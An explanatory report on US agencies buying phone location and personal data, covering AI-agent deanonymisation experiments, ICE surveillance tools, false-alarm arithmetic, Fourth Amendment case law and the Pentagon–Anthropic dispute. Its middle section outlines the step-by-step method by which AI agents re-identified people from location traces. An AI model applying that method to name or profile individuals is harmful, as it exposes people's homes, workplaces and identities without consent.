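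Language models have a bigger advantage with ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify them. It correctly named 226 (67%) and gave 25 wrong names, for $1 to $4 a person. In a separate test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. With the system set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. The researchers acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

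A phone's location history contains no writing, so these results don't apply to it directly. They are relevant to ICE because it bought Webloc together with Tangles, which collects social media posts. In principle, an AI agent could match a phone's movements to an account whose owner writes about the same places. There is no public evidence that ICE does this.

ICE's ELITE tool, made by the software company Palantir, helps officers find people to deport. According to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's 2025 AI inventory, language models extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. Officers used to do this by hand.

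### Putting a name to a device

Suppose an analyst is looking for a nurse's device among 1,000 that spend the night in one neighbourhood. If 1 in 500 of them also spends weekdays at the nurse's hospital, about two devices remain, the nurse's and a stranger's. If 1 in 20 residents regularly goes to the nurse's gym, checking for gym visits has a 95% chance of ruling out the stranger and leaving only the nurse's device.

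These numbers are illustrative, and the arithmetic assumes that people's habits are independent of each other. That assumption would fail for a couple who live together, work at the same hospital and share a gym.

This kind of filtering doesn't require AI. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a phone dataset. But a unique record may still have no name attached. To name the person, an analyst also needs an outside source, such as a directory that lists who lives at an address, and finding and checking such sources used to be slow. In 2007 John Krumm tried to automate the process with two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers. His software estimated where each driver lived, looked up the location in a free online phone directory, and named about 5% of the drivers.

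Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave the same job to AI agents. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. They modelled the noise and gaps on a real broker's data and added false leisure stops to make the task harder. The agents then worked through the following steps:

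1. Divide the map into cells of roughly 111 by 76 metres, find the busiest ones, and look inside those for the busiest spot. A spot that is busy on nights and weekends is probably a home, and one that is busy on weekdays is probably a workplace.
2. Convert the coordinates into addresses and list possible employers.
3. Check a national register for the type of building. A detached house can lead to one household, while a large apartment block may end the search.
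4. Search public directories and registers for residents, and compare them with the possible employers.
5. Look for independent confirmation on social media and other sites, and give a name only if the evidence is strong enough.

The researchers had searched the web themselves and judged that 25 of the 43 people could be identified. The agents correctly named 18 of those 25 and gave one wrong name. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24.

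At that price, an attempt on a million devices would cost $2.24 million, about as much as ICE's latest order from Penlink. A project of that size might run into obstacles that a test on 43 people does not reveal, since directory sites try to block automated searches. Real location data may also be less precise than the simulated data, and some countries have no equivalent of the Swiss building register. But a real trace would include real leisure stops, which could give an agent more clues.

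The comparison with Krumm's 5% may overstate AI's importance. Krumm used real drivers, worse address software and a directory that lacked 43% of the drivers' addresses. Thees and colleagues did not test a modern system without AI or time a human analyst, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the language model. The experiment is much better evidence that identifying a device's owner has become cheap, which is enough to support the attorneys general's reply to the defence that the data is pseudonymised.

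Sellers could respond by altering the data before release, but this is hard to do well. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) describes an attack on anonymised movement data from 100,000 people in Japan. The researchers recovered the true dates from patterns such as weekends, public holidays and surges of activity at events. These dates make it possible to compare a person's movements with outside records, though they do not identify anyone by themselves.

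### Home, work, religion and health

Software can guess where people live from where their phones are at night, and where they work from where their phones are during the day. Webloc's 2021 documents list inferred home, inferred workplace and most visited places among its data. According to the sales proposal to the police of El Salvador, both addresses can safely be deduced from its heat map of one phone's locations in Singapore. Wi-Fi network names can also help, because people sometimes use their surname.

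The simplest version of this method makes many mistakes. In a dataset from Shenzhen, China, the community that a person visited most often was their recorded home community for only 71.4% of people, according to *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026). Outdated records may explain some of the mismatches, and a rule that used only night-time locations would probably do better.

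Inferring religion or health is technically just as simple. A program compares a phone's coordinates with a list of mosques, churches or clinics and counts the visits. Interpreting the visits is harder. Someone who goes to a dialysis centre three times a week could be a patient, a nurse or a patient's driver, and the length of each visit only partly distinguishes them. The filtering of sensitive places that Penlink describes would prevent much of this inference if it works.

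Language models can attempt less obvious inferences, with mixed results so far. *HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) turned the movements of 6,000 simulated people into written diaries and asked two small models to infer each person's age, income and education. The better model chose the right age group 44% of the time, income bracket 29% and education level 25%. Random guessing would give 25%, 17% and 20%. A conventional model trained on labelled examples generally did better, with accuracies between about 41% and 68%, but the language models needed no such examples, which are hard to get for location data. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported the work.

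Advertising data reveals more. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model could infer facts about 891 Australian volunteers solely from the Facebook ads each had seen, 435,000 in total. The table compares the model's accuracy with guesses drawn at random from the makeup of the Australian population.

| Trait | Language model | Random draw from population |
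|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% |
| Age (seven groups) | 41% | 15% |
| Employment status | 62% | 47% |
| Education | 45% | 27% |
| Preferred party | 40% | 20% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 8% |

The employment result is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the most common status would have been right 57% of the time. The income result is no better than chance, although the wrong guesses tended to be closer to the truth than random ones.

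Chen and colleagues also gave 100 short browsing sessions to six people and to several models. The best models did about as well as the people at guessing gender and clearly better at guessing education and employment. By the researchers' estimate, the AI analysis cost 1/223 as much as the human analysis, and it was 52 times faster. Someone who wants a rough profile of everyone may accept an error rate that would be unacceptable in a single investigation.

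### A daily profile

Software can arrange a phone's regular locations on a timeline. Webloc can show a phone's movements on a map or its recorded positions in Google Street View. Release notes from September 2022 describe a feature that looks for links between devices, and so between their owners, based on the places they have visited. For example, two phones that are at the same address every night probably belong to people who live together.

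A language model can turn the timeline into prose. In Xie and colleagues' diaries, a typical line gives the day, the hours, the name of the place and the likely purpose of the visit. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that uses raw movement data to produce a likely occupation, a sequence of activities and a written account of the person's life. The method's developers reported no quantitative measure of accuracy. Someone reading a fluent account might not realize that half the day is missing from the data, or that the phone was in a building with forty businesses.

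Agents can also collect the material for a profile. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which four agents work together to gather a pseudonymous user's posts and extract personal details from them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) argues that bulk data is of limited use if analysts have to review each record by hand, and that AI removes this constraint. It predicts comprehensive reconstructions of people's movements, associations, habits and beliefs, at a falling cost for each additional person. The experiments support the prediction about cost but give much less reason to expect the reconstructions to be accurate, particularly about beliefs.

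### Ranking and flagging people

The simplest flags are rule-based alerts, which don't need a language model. Webloc can send one when a phone under surveillance appears somewhere new or when an unfamiliar phone enters a monitored area.

Immigration agencies were using software to search social media for suspect posts well before modern chatbots. They have used one system, GOST, since 2014, and ICE has paid its maker more than $10 million since 2017, according to TechSpot's *US immigration enforcement used an AI-powered tool to scan social media posts*. ICE also scores people it has detained. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* describes two tools, the "Hurricane Score" and the "Risk Classification Assessment", that inform decisions about whether to release people or monitor them electronically. DHS does not tell the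 person or their lawyer what the tool produced.

Language models can rank material that someone would otherwise have to read. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, ICE uses one to summarise and categorise tips from the public so that staff can reach urgent ones sooner. A bad summary could push an important tip down the queue or make a malicious one look credible.

### What federal tools are documented to do

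Leaked Tangles training manuals reviewed by Citizen Lab explain how to find accounts by name, email address, phone number or keyword, and study what their owners post and whom they know. A user can save the results as a "target card" and receive alerts about new activity. The software can recognise objects and landmarks in photos and search for a person by face. It can also analyse the sentiment of a target's posts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026).

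The consequences can be serious even without new AI. In 2020 DHS used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon, according to an internal report that Senator Wyden published. A Cobwebs training manual from the same year used activist groups, protesters and a journalist as example targets. A later manual explained how to target people involved in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

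Penlink also sells CoAnalyst, a generative AI product for investigations. Hungary's government bought licences for it in March 2026, along with an AI package for Tangles that includes face recognition and automated insights. The public description of ICE's order does not mention CoAnalyst.

Customs and Border Protection has several tools for searching social media, including products from Fivecast and Dataminr, according to 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* describes another tool, NexisXplore, which detects and translates text and recognises images. It presents possible matches for an officer to review, and can find phone numbers and email addresses the agency did not already have.

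ELITE comes closer to what critics fear. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE, the Tool Palantir Made for ICE* describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their address. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) reports that the data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services and other government agencies, and includes records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Neither article mentions data from brokers, so a ban on purchases would have little effect on ELITE as publicly described.

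DHS describes ELITE much more narrowly, writing that the AI's outputs are limited to address data and are not a principal basis for decisions. It therefore exempted the tool from the safeguards for "high-impact" AI, one of 46 active uses it treated this way, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Yet 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that an ICE official testified that the agency uses ELITE to find neighbourhoods to raid. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the DHS inventory entry covers the language model and the official was describing the whole tool. But if officers choose a neighbourhood from addresses on a map, and a model extracted some of those addresses, the AI plays a larger part than the exemption implies.

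The coalition that wrote to the party leaders in March feared that agencies would use purchased data to "supercharge AI-powered surveillance", in the words of Demand Progress' letter. In its complete form, such a system would link everyone's purchased records, identify the devices' owners, and continually score the whole population. No public document shows a federal agency operating one. The documented tools answer analysts' questions, and the language models are used for much narrower tasks, extracting addresses in ELITE and summarising and categorising tips in the tip line. Among the tools that use purchased data, Webloc comes closest to such a system. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* reported that ICE can use it to monitor every phone in a neighbourhood and follow the owners home or to work.

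The public record has gaps, however. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found most of the early AI inventories incomplete or inaccurate. The experiments suggest that an agency with the data could build much of such a system from products already on sale, if the AI companies' terms of use allowed it.

### The false alarm problem

A system that searches for something very rare will produce mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. Suppose the United States has 250 million adults, of whom 2,500 are targets, such as people planning an attack. A program flags 99% of the targets and 1% of everyone else. It flags 2,475 targets and about 2.5 million people who are not targets, so only about 1 flagged person in 1,000 is a target.

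For half of the flags to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only about 1 person in 100,000. Checking each flag by hand would also be impractical, because 2.5 million flags at 15 minutes each would take 625,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 300 analysts.

The same program does much better when someone has already narrowed the search. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and each smaller group contains one real target.

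| People or devices searched | Real targets | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 million adults | 2,500 | 2,475 | About 2.5 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 devices near one crime scene | 1 | About 1 | About 10 | About 1 in 11 |
| 10 devices seen at two crime scenes | 1 | About 1 | About 0.1 | About 11 in 12 |

Even the search around one crime scene produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the offender left their phone at home, or the data does not include that phone, every flag is false.

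A developer can reduce false alarms by making the program answer only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of answers that are correct:

Precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people searched who have a true match in the data. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to someone else. F is the share of people with no true match for whom the system returns a match anyway. With π at 1 in 100,000, T at 99%, M at zero and F at 1%, the formula gives the same 1 in 1,000 as the example above.

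The researchers estimate that even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find at least 9% of those people, with 90% of its answers correct. If so, a cautious system could avoid large numbers of false alarms, though it would miss most of its targets. But by the formula, F would have to be about one in a million, and the researchers tested only 5,000 profiles that had no match, which is too few to establish such a low error rate.

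### Narrow queries and human checks

Defenders of these tools can reply that investigators start with a crime, a place or a suspect rather than screening 250 million people, and that they check the software's results before acting. If agencies work this way, the calculation for the whole population does not reflect how the tools are used.

Some evidence from local police supports this. The Los Angeles Police Department queried its Cobwebs system 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023, though these figures do not separate Tangles from Webloc. Dallas police said Webloc was not widely used, and a sheriff's office in Arizona said one of its analysts had used it only a few times. In Tucson, officers looked for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries. After each crime, the phones ended up at the same apartment, and the search also led to a bar where the suspect worked and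 to his former girlfriend. This resembles the last row of the table, where using several locations has already ruled out most strangers.

In a case in Goliad County, Texas, police found a receipt from a shop while investigating a suspected smuggler. An analyst then found six phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint. At least some of the phones presumably belonged to people who had nothing to do with smuggling. The sheriff did not say whether the leads produced an arrest.

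The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of how narrow they are, because one query can cover a whole neighbourhood. When ICE uses ELITE to choose places to raid, it starts with an area instead of a suspect. But the phone searches in Tucson and Goliad County also started with places, so starting with a place can be part of an ordinary investigation.

The evidence that people check the results comes mostly from the agencies. DHS wrote that officers review and validate ELITE's outputs before acting. It also wrote that officers use CBP's social media tool for "targeted queries" and never as the sole basis for a decision. In the same entry, however, DHS listed pre-deployment testing, independent review, monitoring and operator training as still in progress, although the tool had been in operation since January 2025. The inspector general's finding that supervisors never reviewed the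 logs of phone-tracking searches is another reason to doubt the agencies' assurances.

Courts could provide an independent check because defendants can challenge how police identified them, but there is little sign of this so far. Citizen Lab reported that the Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration attorneys, and none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that either the technology was a huge waste of money or the police were hiding it from judges and defendants. Another possibility is that police use the tools only for early leads and then build their cases on other evidence, so a defendant might never learn that a search of purchased data had first made them a suspect.

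## Why agencies can buy data without a warrant

Federal agencies can buy personal data without a warrant because of two gaps in the law. No court appears to have directly decided whether buying such data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, and the main federal law on communications records does not apply to data brokers.

### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". An agency generally needs a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, though there are exceptions for emergencies. If buying data is not a search, the amendment does not require a warrant, however much the data reveals.

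Courts at first decided whether a search had occurred by asking whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. That changed in 1967, when the Supreme Court held in Katz v. United States that the FBI had conducted a search by recording a man's calls with a device attached to the outside of a public telephone booth. Under the test from that case, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person tries to keep private, if society is prepared to accept that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

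The attorneys general quote this test just before they call the wholesale collection of location data "simply unreasonable", which conflates two questions. A court first asks whether the expectation of privacy was reasonable, to decide whether there was a search. If there was, the court then asks whether the search was reasonable, which usually depends on whether the agency had a warrant. Agencies that buy data say there was no search, so in their view the second question does not arise.

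Their position draws on two cases from the 1970s. In United States v. Miller (1976), investigators obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), police obtained the numbers a robbery suspect dialled. The Court ruled against both men, reasoning that they had voluntarily given the information to a company and taken the risk that it would reach the government. This reasoning became the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business.

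Applied strictly, the third-party doctrine would leave phone users with very little protection. Someone who lets a weather app see their location has given it to a business, and could not object under the Fourth Amendment if an agency later subpoenaed or bought the data.

### Carpenter v. United States

The Court declined to go that far in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained records from two phone companies showing which cell sites, or phone masts, Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. They had court orders but no warrant. The orders required only reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant.

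One company's records covered 127 days and contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. Each point placed the phone within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. That was precise enough to put it near four of the robberies.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had conducted a search and generally needed a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts gave two main reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. First, a record of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of phone numbers or bank transactions, because it can show visits to doctors, political offices and private homes. Second, phone users do not share their location in the ordinary sense, because phones create the record automatically and are hard to live without. Roberts was also troubled that the phone companies kept such records on everyone, which allowed police to choose a suspect and then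 look back through his movements.

The holding applies to any request for seven days or more, not only to periods as long as the 127 days, because police had asked the second company for only a week of records. Roberts called the decision narrow. It left Miller and Smith in place and did not cover shorter periods or requests for every phone that had connected to a particular cell tower. The Court also did not have to consider purchases of data, because police had obtained all of Carpenter's records by legal demand.

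### Two readings of the decision

Agencies that buy location data read Carpenter as a limit on what the government can force a company to hand over. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the decision required a warrant to buy or use commercially available data for intelligence purposes. The argument for purchases runs roughly as follows:

1. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not private companies, so a broker that collects data for its own business does not conduct a search.
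2. The broker then sells the data willingly. In Maryland v. Macon (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had neither searched nor seized anything.
3. The people in the data agreed to share their locations with apps, and the records carry advertising IDs instead of names. They are therefore different from the phone company records in Carpenter.

The first step has an exception. If a company gathers data at the government's request, it can count as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to the collection itself.

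*DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data* (Venkatesh and Yu, 2026) describes a two-page ICE legal memo that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained through a lawsuit. The memo is heavily redacted, but it appears to distinguish the purchased data from the data in *Carpenter* on the grounds that it is tied to advertising IDs and not to names or phone numbers. The Department of Homeland Security's privacy officer saw the weakness in this argument and wrote that Customs and Border Protection should explain how advertising IDs "become linked to an individual" during its analysis.

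Critics read Carpenter as a decision about what the data reveals, and argue that a week of someone's movements is as private when police buy the data as when they demand it. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, argues that the Constitution protects much of the data that agencies buy. He found that most government bodies had concluded that they could avoid its restrictions by buying data, although some had decided that the Fourth Amendment does regulate purchases. In 2021, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service warned two senators that courts might apply Carpenter's reasoning to location data sold by marketers.

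Senator Tom Cotton's comparison with rubbish left at the kerb refers to a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court allowed police to search rubbish bags without a warrant. But few people know that an app is selling their movements, whereas people who put out rubbish know that a stranger could go through it. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that people lock their phones with passcodes or facial recognition, and that the sale of app data basically undoes that protection.

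Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, prefers to compare a data purchase to FBI agents paying a landlord for the key to a tenant's apartment. The Court has long held that a landlord cannot consent to a police search of a tenant's home, and paying the landlord would not change that. But the analogy works only if a location history belongs to the person it describes, as a home belongs to its tenant. If it belongs to the broker, as the magazines in Macon belonged to the shop, the government's reading is right.

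Carpenter v. United States partly supports the critics. The Supreme Court held that Carpenter had a right to privacy in his phone records, even though the phone companies had created them, kept them for their own purposes and, by any ordinary standard, owned them. But the companies had not chosen to hand the records over, so the case does not settle whether agencies need a warrant when the owner is willing to sell.

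The government can also argue, without relying on ownership, that if any business can buy a person's location history, it seems odd to forbid only the police to look at it. Police may generally observe what any member of the public could, and the Court has allowed them to look into a fenced garden from an aeroplane for that reason. Critics can answer that these kinds of exposure are very different, because a person can see that a garden is open to the sky but not who has bought their phone's records. Police, unlike advertisers, can also arrest people based on what they find.

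### Chatrie v. United States

Three months after the attorneys general wrote to Congress, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) removed some of the support for the government's reading. The case began in May 2019, when a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over location data for the phones in a particular area.

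The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. Google first gave police anonymised data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, including movements outside the area. Police then asked for the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie, who was later charged with the robbery.

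The government argued that police had never needed the warrant because they had not conducted a search. It said that two hours of data revealed too little and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. The Court rejected both arguments on 29 June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed for different reasons that there had been a search, making the vote six to three.

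Kagan wrote that the amendment applies however little the government obtains. Even two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and police can choose which two hours to see from a complete record. She also noted that Google repeatedly urged people to turn the service on, but its prompts did not tell them how often or how precisely it would record their movements. People do not give up their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court.

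Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the case was no different from Miller. Google used the location data for its own business, including targeted advertising, and had told users it might share the data with law enforcement. Only about a third of account holders had turned the service on, which suggested to him that people could manage without it.

The Supreme Court said nothing about purchases, but its decision affects the arguments for them in several ways:

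- **Short searches.** An agency can no longer defend a purchase by saying that it looked at only a few hours of someone's movements.
- **Consent.** The argument that users agreed to share their locations is much weaker. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, point out that people may at least know they are using a feature such as Location History. They are much less likely to expect a flashlight or prayer app to pass their movements to a broker.
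- **Advertising IDs.** Google withheld names until the last of its three disclosures, and the Court told the appeals court to examine the warrant at every step. It evidently thought that the Fourth Amendment applied before anyone had a name, which is hard to reconcile with ICE's memo. The majority did not, however, discuss anonymised data as a separate question.

Kagan's opinion does not rule out the argument that a willing sale is not a search, and both sides can quote it. Early on, she writes that police intrude on a protected interest "when they demand the information", which supports the government's position. Later she writes that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" location information, which would also cover a purchase. She was describing a case in which police had made a demand, so neither phrase should carry much weight.

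Location History also differs from a broker's records in that users could view, edit and delete it. Kagan compared it to a personal journal. Gorsuch would have asked only whether the data was Chatrie's property, and he relied on this kind of control to conclude that it was. Hardly anyone can inspect or correct a broker's file about their phone, so a purchase might be harder to challenge under his approach. This lack of control should matter less under the majority's approach, because Carpenter protected phone company records, which most people never see either.

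Laperruque and Ringrose conclude that the Court has laid a foundation for closing the data broker loophole but has not closed it. That seems right for phone locations, where the critics now have the stronger argument.

### Data other than phone locations

The constitutional case is weaker for other kinds of purchased data. A commentary by TeachPrivacy, a privacy law site, describes Chatrie as part of "the slow death" of the third-party doctrine. But Miller remains good law, and Alito pointed out that police still don't need a warrant for bank records. He asked whether they would now need one for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and complained that the majority had given no way to tell.

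Laperruque and Ringrose think it did. They find two tests in the opinion: whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether the person wanted the company to see and use it. Airline bookings would probably do badly on the second test. A traveller gives a travel agency a name, a route and a card number so that the agency will use them, much as Miller gave cheques to his bank to process.

It is less clear whether search histories are protected. In 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer who has written about both cases. Another court might decide differently after Chatrie, because a search can reveal as much about someone's health or religion as a visit to a clinic or church.

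The attorneys general want Congress to cover browsing history and all "sensitive personal data" as well as location. That goes well beyond what courts have so far found in the Constitution, even if the critics are right about Carpenter.

### Why the question rarely reaches a judge

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* said after Chatrie that no court appeared to have directly decided whether buying location data from a broker is a search. Carpenter and Chatrie both reached the Supreme Court because a defendant knew where the evidence against him had come from and asked a judge to exclude it. A defendant who does not know that police searched purchased data cannot challenge its use.

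Companies sell the data on terms that make defendants less likely to find out it was used. Several federal agencies have bought Locate X, a phone-tracking product from Babel Street. Under its published terms, customers could not use the data as the basis for a warrant or subpoena, or cite it in court documents. An agent could still use Locate X for leads and build the case on other evidence. Lawyers call this parallel construction when the aim is to hide how the investigation began.

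Resch's account explains well why there are so few rulings, but it cannot show how often agencies conceal a search in this way, since successful concealment would leave little evidence. However, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defence. If purchased data placed a defendant's phone miles from the crime, they could not lawfully withhold it just because a vendor's terms discouraged its use in court.

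A defendant who does learn about the data may still lose, because courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found the geofence warrant unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence for this reason. Judges could reject a challenge to purchased data in the same way, without deciding whether the purchase was a search.

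Agencies' lawyers and privacy staff have had to work without an answer from the courts. DHS once paused all projects using data from the broker Venntel because of unanswered privacy and legal questions, according to the ACLU's *New Records Detail DHS Purchase and Use of Vast Quantities*. Laperruque and Ringrose expect litigation to take years and think Congress could settle the matter sooner.

### The gap in communications privacy law

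Congress has restricted access to some records that the Constitution may not protect. The most important example is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which the attorneys general offer as a model of how to keep up with technology.

The act applies mainly to companies that carry or store communications for their customers, such as phone companies and email services. Section 2702 generally bars them from voluntarily giving customers' messages or records to the government. Section 2703 sets out when the government can demand the information with a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. If the FBI offered a phone company money for a customer's records, the company would usually have to refuse.

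The act generally leaves data brokers free to sell to the government because they do not carry calls or store emails for the people in their files. It also bars a phone company from giving customer records to an agency, but does not bar it from giving those records, as opposed to the contents of messages, to a private business. Unless another law forbids that sale, the business can then sell the records to the agency.

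Resch reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, describes such data as "effectively laundered through a middleman". That description fits records that started with a phone company, but it fits most location data less well, because that data comes from apps and advertising auctions. The act probably never restricted many of those sources, so an agency could buy from them directly. Requiring brokers to follow the same rules as phone companies would therefore leave a gap unless the rules also covered the apps.

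The gap also helps explain FBI director Kash Patel's testimony that the bureau's purchases were consistent with the act. He may well have been right, because buying data from a company that the act does not cover is unlikely to violate it. Other federal privacy laws, some of which cover particular industries or types of information, generally do not regulate sales of personal data to government agencies, according to EPIC.

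### The Privacy Act and the E-Government Act

Two other laws apply to the agency that buys the data. One, the Privacy Act of 1974, regulates the files that agencies keep on people. According to the letter, one of the act's supporters wanted to make it "legally impossible" for the government to put together anything like a "'1984' personal dossier" on a citizen.

The act requires agencies to publish notices and keep only necessary data, and it limits how they share records with other agencies. These rules apply to a "system of records", meaning a group of records under an agency's control from which the agency retrieves information by name or another personal identifier.

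Much purchased data can fall outside this definition. An agency with a licence to search a vendor's database may argue that the records are not under its control. Officers who search by drawing a boundary on a map are not retrieving information by a personal identifier, at least at first. The act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does not cover many of the immigrants ICE is trying to find.

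Agencies whose main work is criminal law enforcement can exempt their systems from many of these rules. They must still publish a basic notice for each exempt system, and they remain subject to restrictions on recording how people exercise their First Amendment rights. Those restrictions do not apply to records within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity.

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires the privacy impact assessments that the DHS inspector general found missing. These assessments make it harder for an agency to buy a database without considering the risks, but an agency can identify serious risks and still buy the data. Neither law requires a judge's approval or a reason to suspect the people in the data.

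### Records based on suspicion

The attorneys general argue that Congress designed the Privacy Act's law enforcement exemption for a different kind of database. They write that police databases in 1974 "did not amass records indiscriminately, but were based on suspicion" about particular people, property or transactions. A file might list a wanted man or a stolen car. A commercial location database includes everyone whose phone has an app that supplies it with location data.

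They take this argument from *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance* (2024), in which the law professors Barry Friedman and Danielle Keats Citron argue that law enforcement agencies should stop collecting bulk personal data on people they have no reason to suspect, at least until certain conditions are met. Elected lawmakers would have to authorise the collection, and it would have to be open to public view. Agencies would need safeguards against harm and evidence that the collection works, and courts would have to be able to review whether it was constitutional.

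The attorneys general make a very similar demand, that mass surveillance stop "until we have controls in place", but Friedman and Citron are more specific about what the controls should be. Their conditions would also address whether a programme should exist at all, which a warrant rule does not. A judge who reads a warrant application sees one investigation and can rarely ask whether a database of everyone's movements is worth having.

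The historical argument is persuasive about the exemption but not about the whole act. In 1974 agencies already held tax, benefit and military records on millions of people they did not suspect of anything, and the act was meant to cover those records. The FBI and the Army had also recently kept files on lawful protesters, so suspicion had not reliably limited what agencies collected. The attorneys general are more convincing when they say that Congress could not have foreseen the scale of collection. An exemption that once let a police agency keep a file on a suspect may now let it keep location records on people who have never come to an officer's attention.

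### The agencies' own rules

In May 2024 the intelligence agencies published a framework for commercially available information, their term for data on sale to the public. Under it, the agencies are to identify especially sensitive data about Americans, document why they are acquiring it, and add safeguards such as limits on who can search it. The framework does not require a warrant, and an administration can change it without congressional approval.

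FedScoop reported that it was unclear in March 2026 whether the framework was still in place. The framework called for regular public reporting, and the intelligence agencies published a report in September 2026, which suggests that at least this part has survived. The report does not prove that agencies follow the framework's other rules.

Law enforcement agencies have not published a similar set of rules. FedScoop asked the FBI in March how it oversees its data purchases and whether it runs audits to prevent misuse. The bureau did not answer either question directly.

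## Limits on surveillance in contracts with AI companies

Near the end of the letter, the attorneys general write that the difficult questions about AI belong in "the public sphere, not the backrooms of private companies". They do not say which companies they mean. When they wrote, the Pentagon was in an open dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, over whether a supplier could forbid the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans. The letter does not mention this dispute, but the attorneys general may have had it in mind.

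### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most public information about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The usage policy they were under had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target on its own. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

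The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to the department that the company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The attorneys general later made much the same argument about surveillance to Congress.

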